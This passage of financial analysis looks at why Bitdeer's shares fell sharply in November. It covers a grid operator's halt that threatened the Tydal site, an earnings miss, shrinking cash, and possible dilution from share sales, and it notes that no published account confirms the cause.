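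Some of the bad news in November concerned only Bitdeer. Statnett's halt on November 9 briefly put Tydal's opening in doubt. The next day Bitdeer reported a loss of $0.46 a share, when analysts had expected $0.34. 24/7 Wall St. wrote that investors were giving the loss less weight than the revenue, which beat the forecast of $256 million by a quarter. The sharp drop in cash may have worried them more, especially with no Tydal loan to replace it. Griffin cited the research service OptimistFi's argument that Bitdeer needs to earn a lasting gross profit "before capital spending overwhelms shareholders".

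These events could plausibly explain why Bitdeer's shares fell further than its rivals', but no published account shows that they do. The Block, as relayed by CoinLab, reported a fall of 61.5 percent in the month to November 27 but did not explain it. Bitdeer may also have pushed the price down by selling shares itself. If it used its $1 billion program in October and November to pay for construction, it added shares to a market that already had too few buyers. The share count at the end of December should show whether it did.
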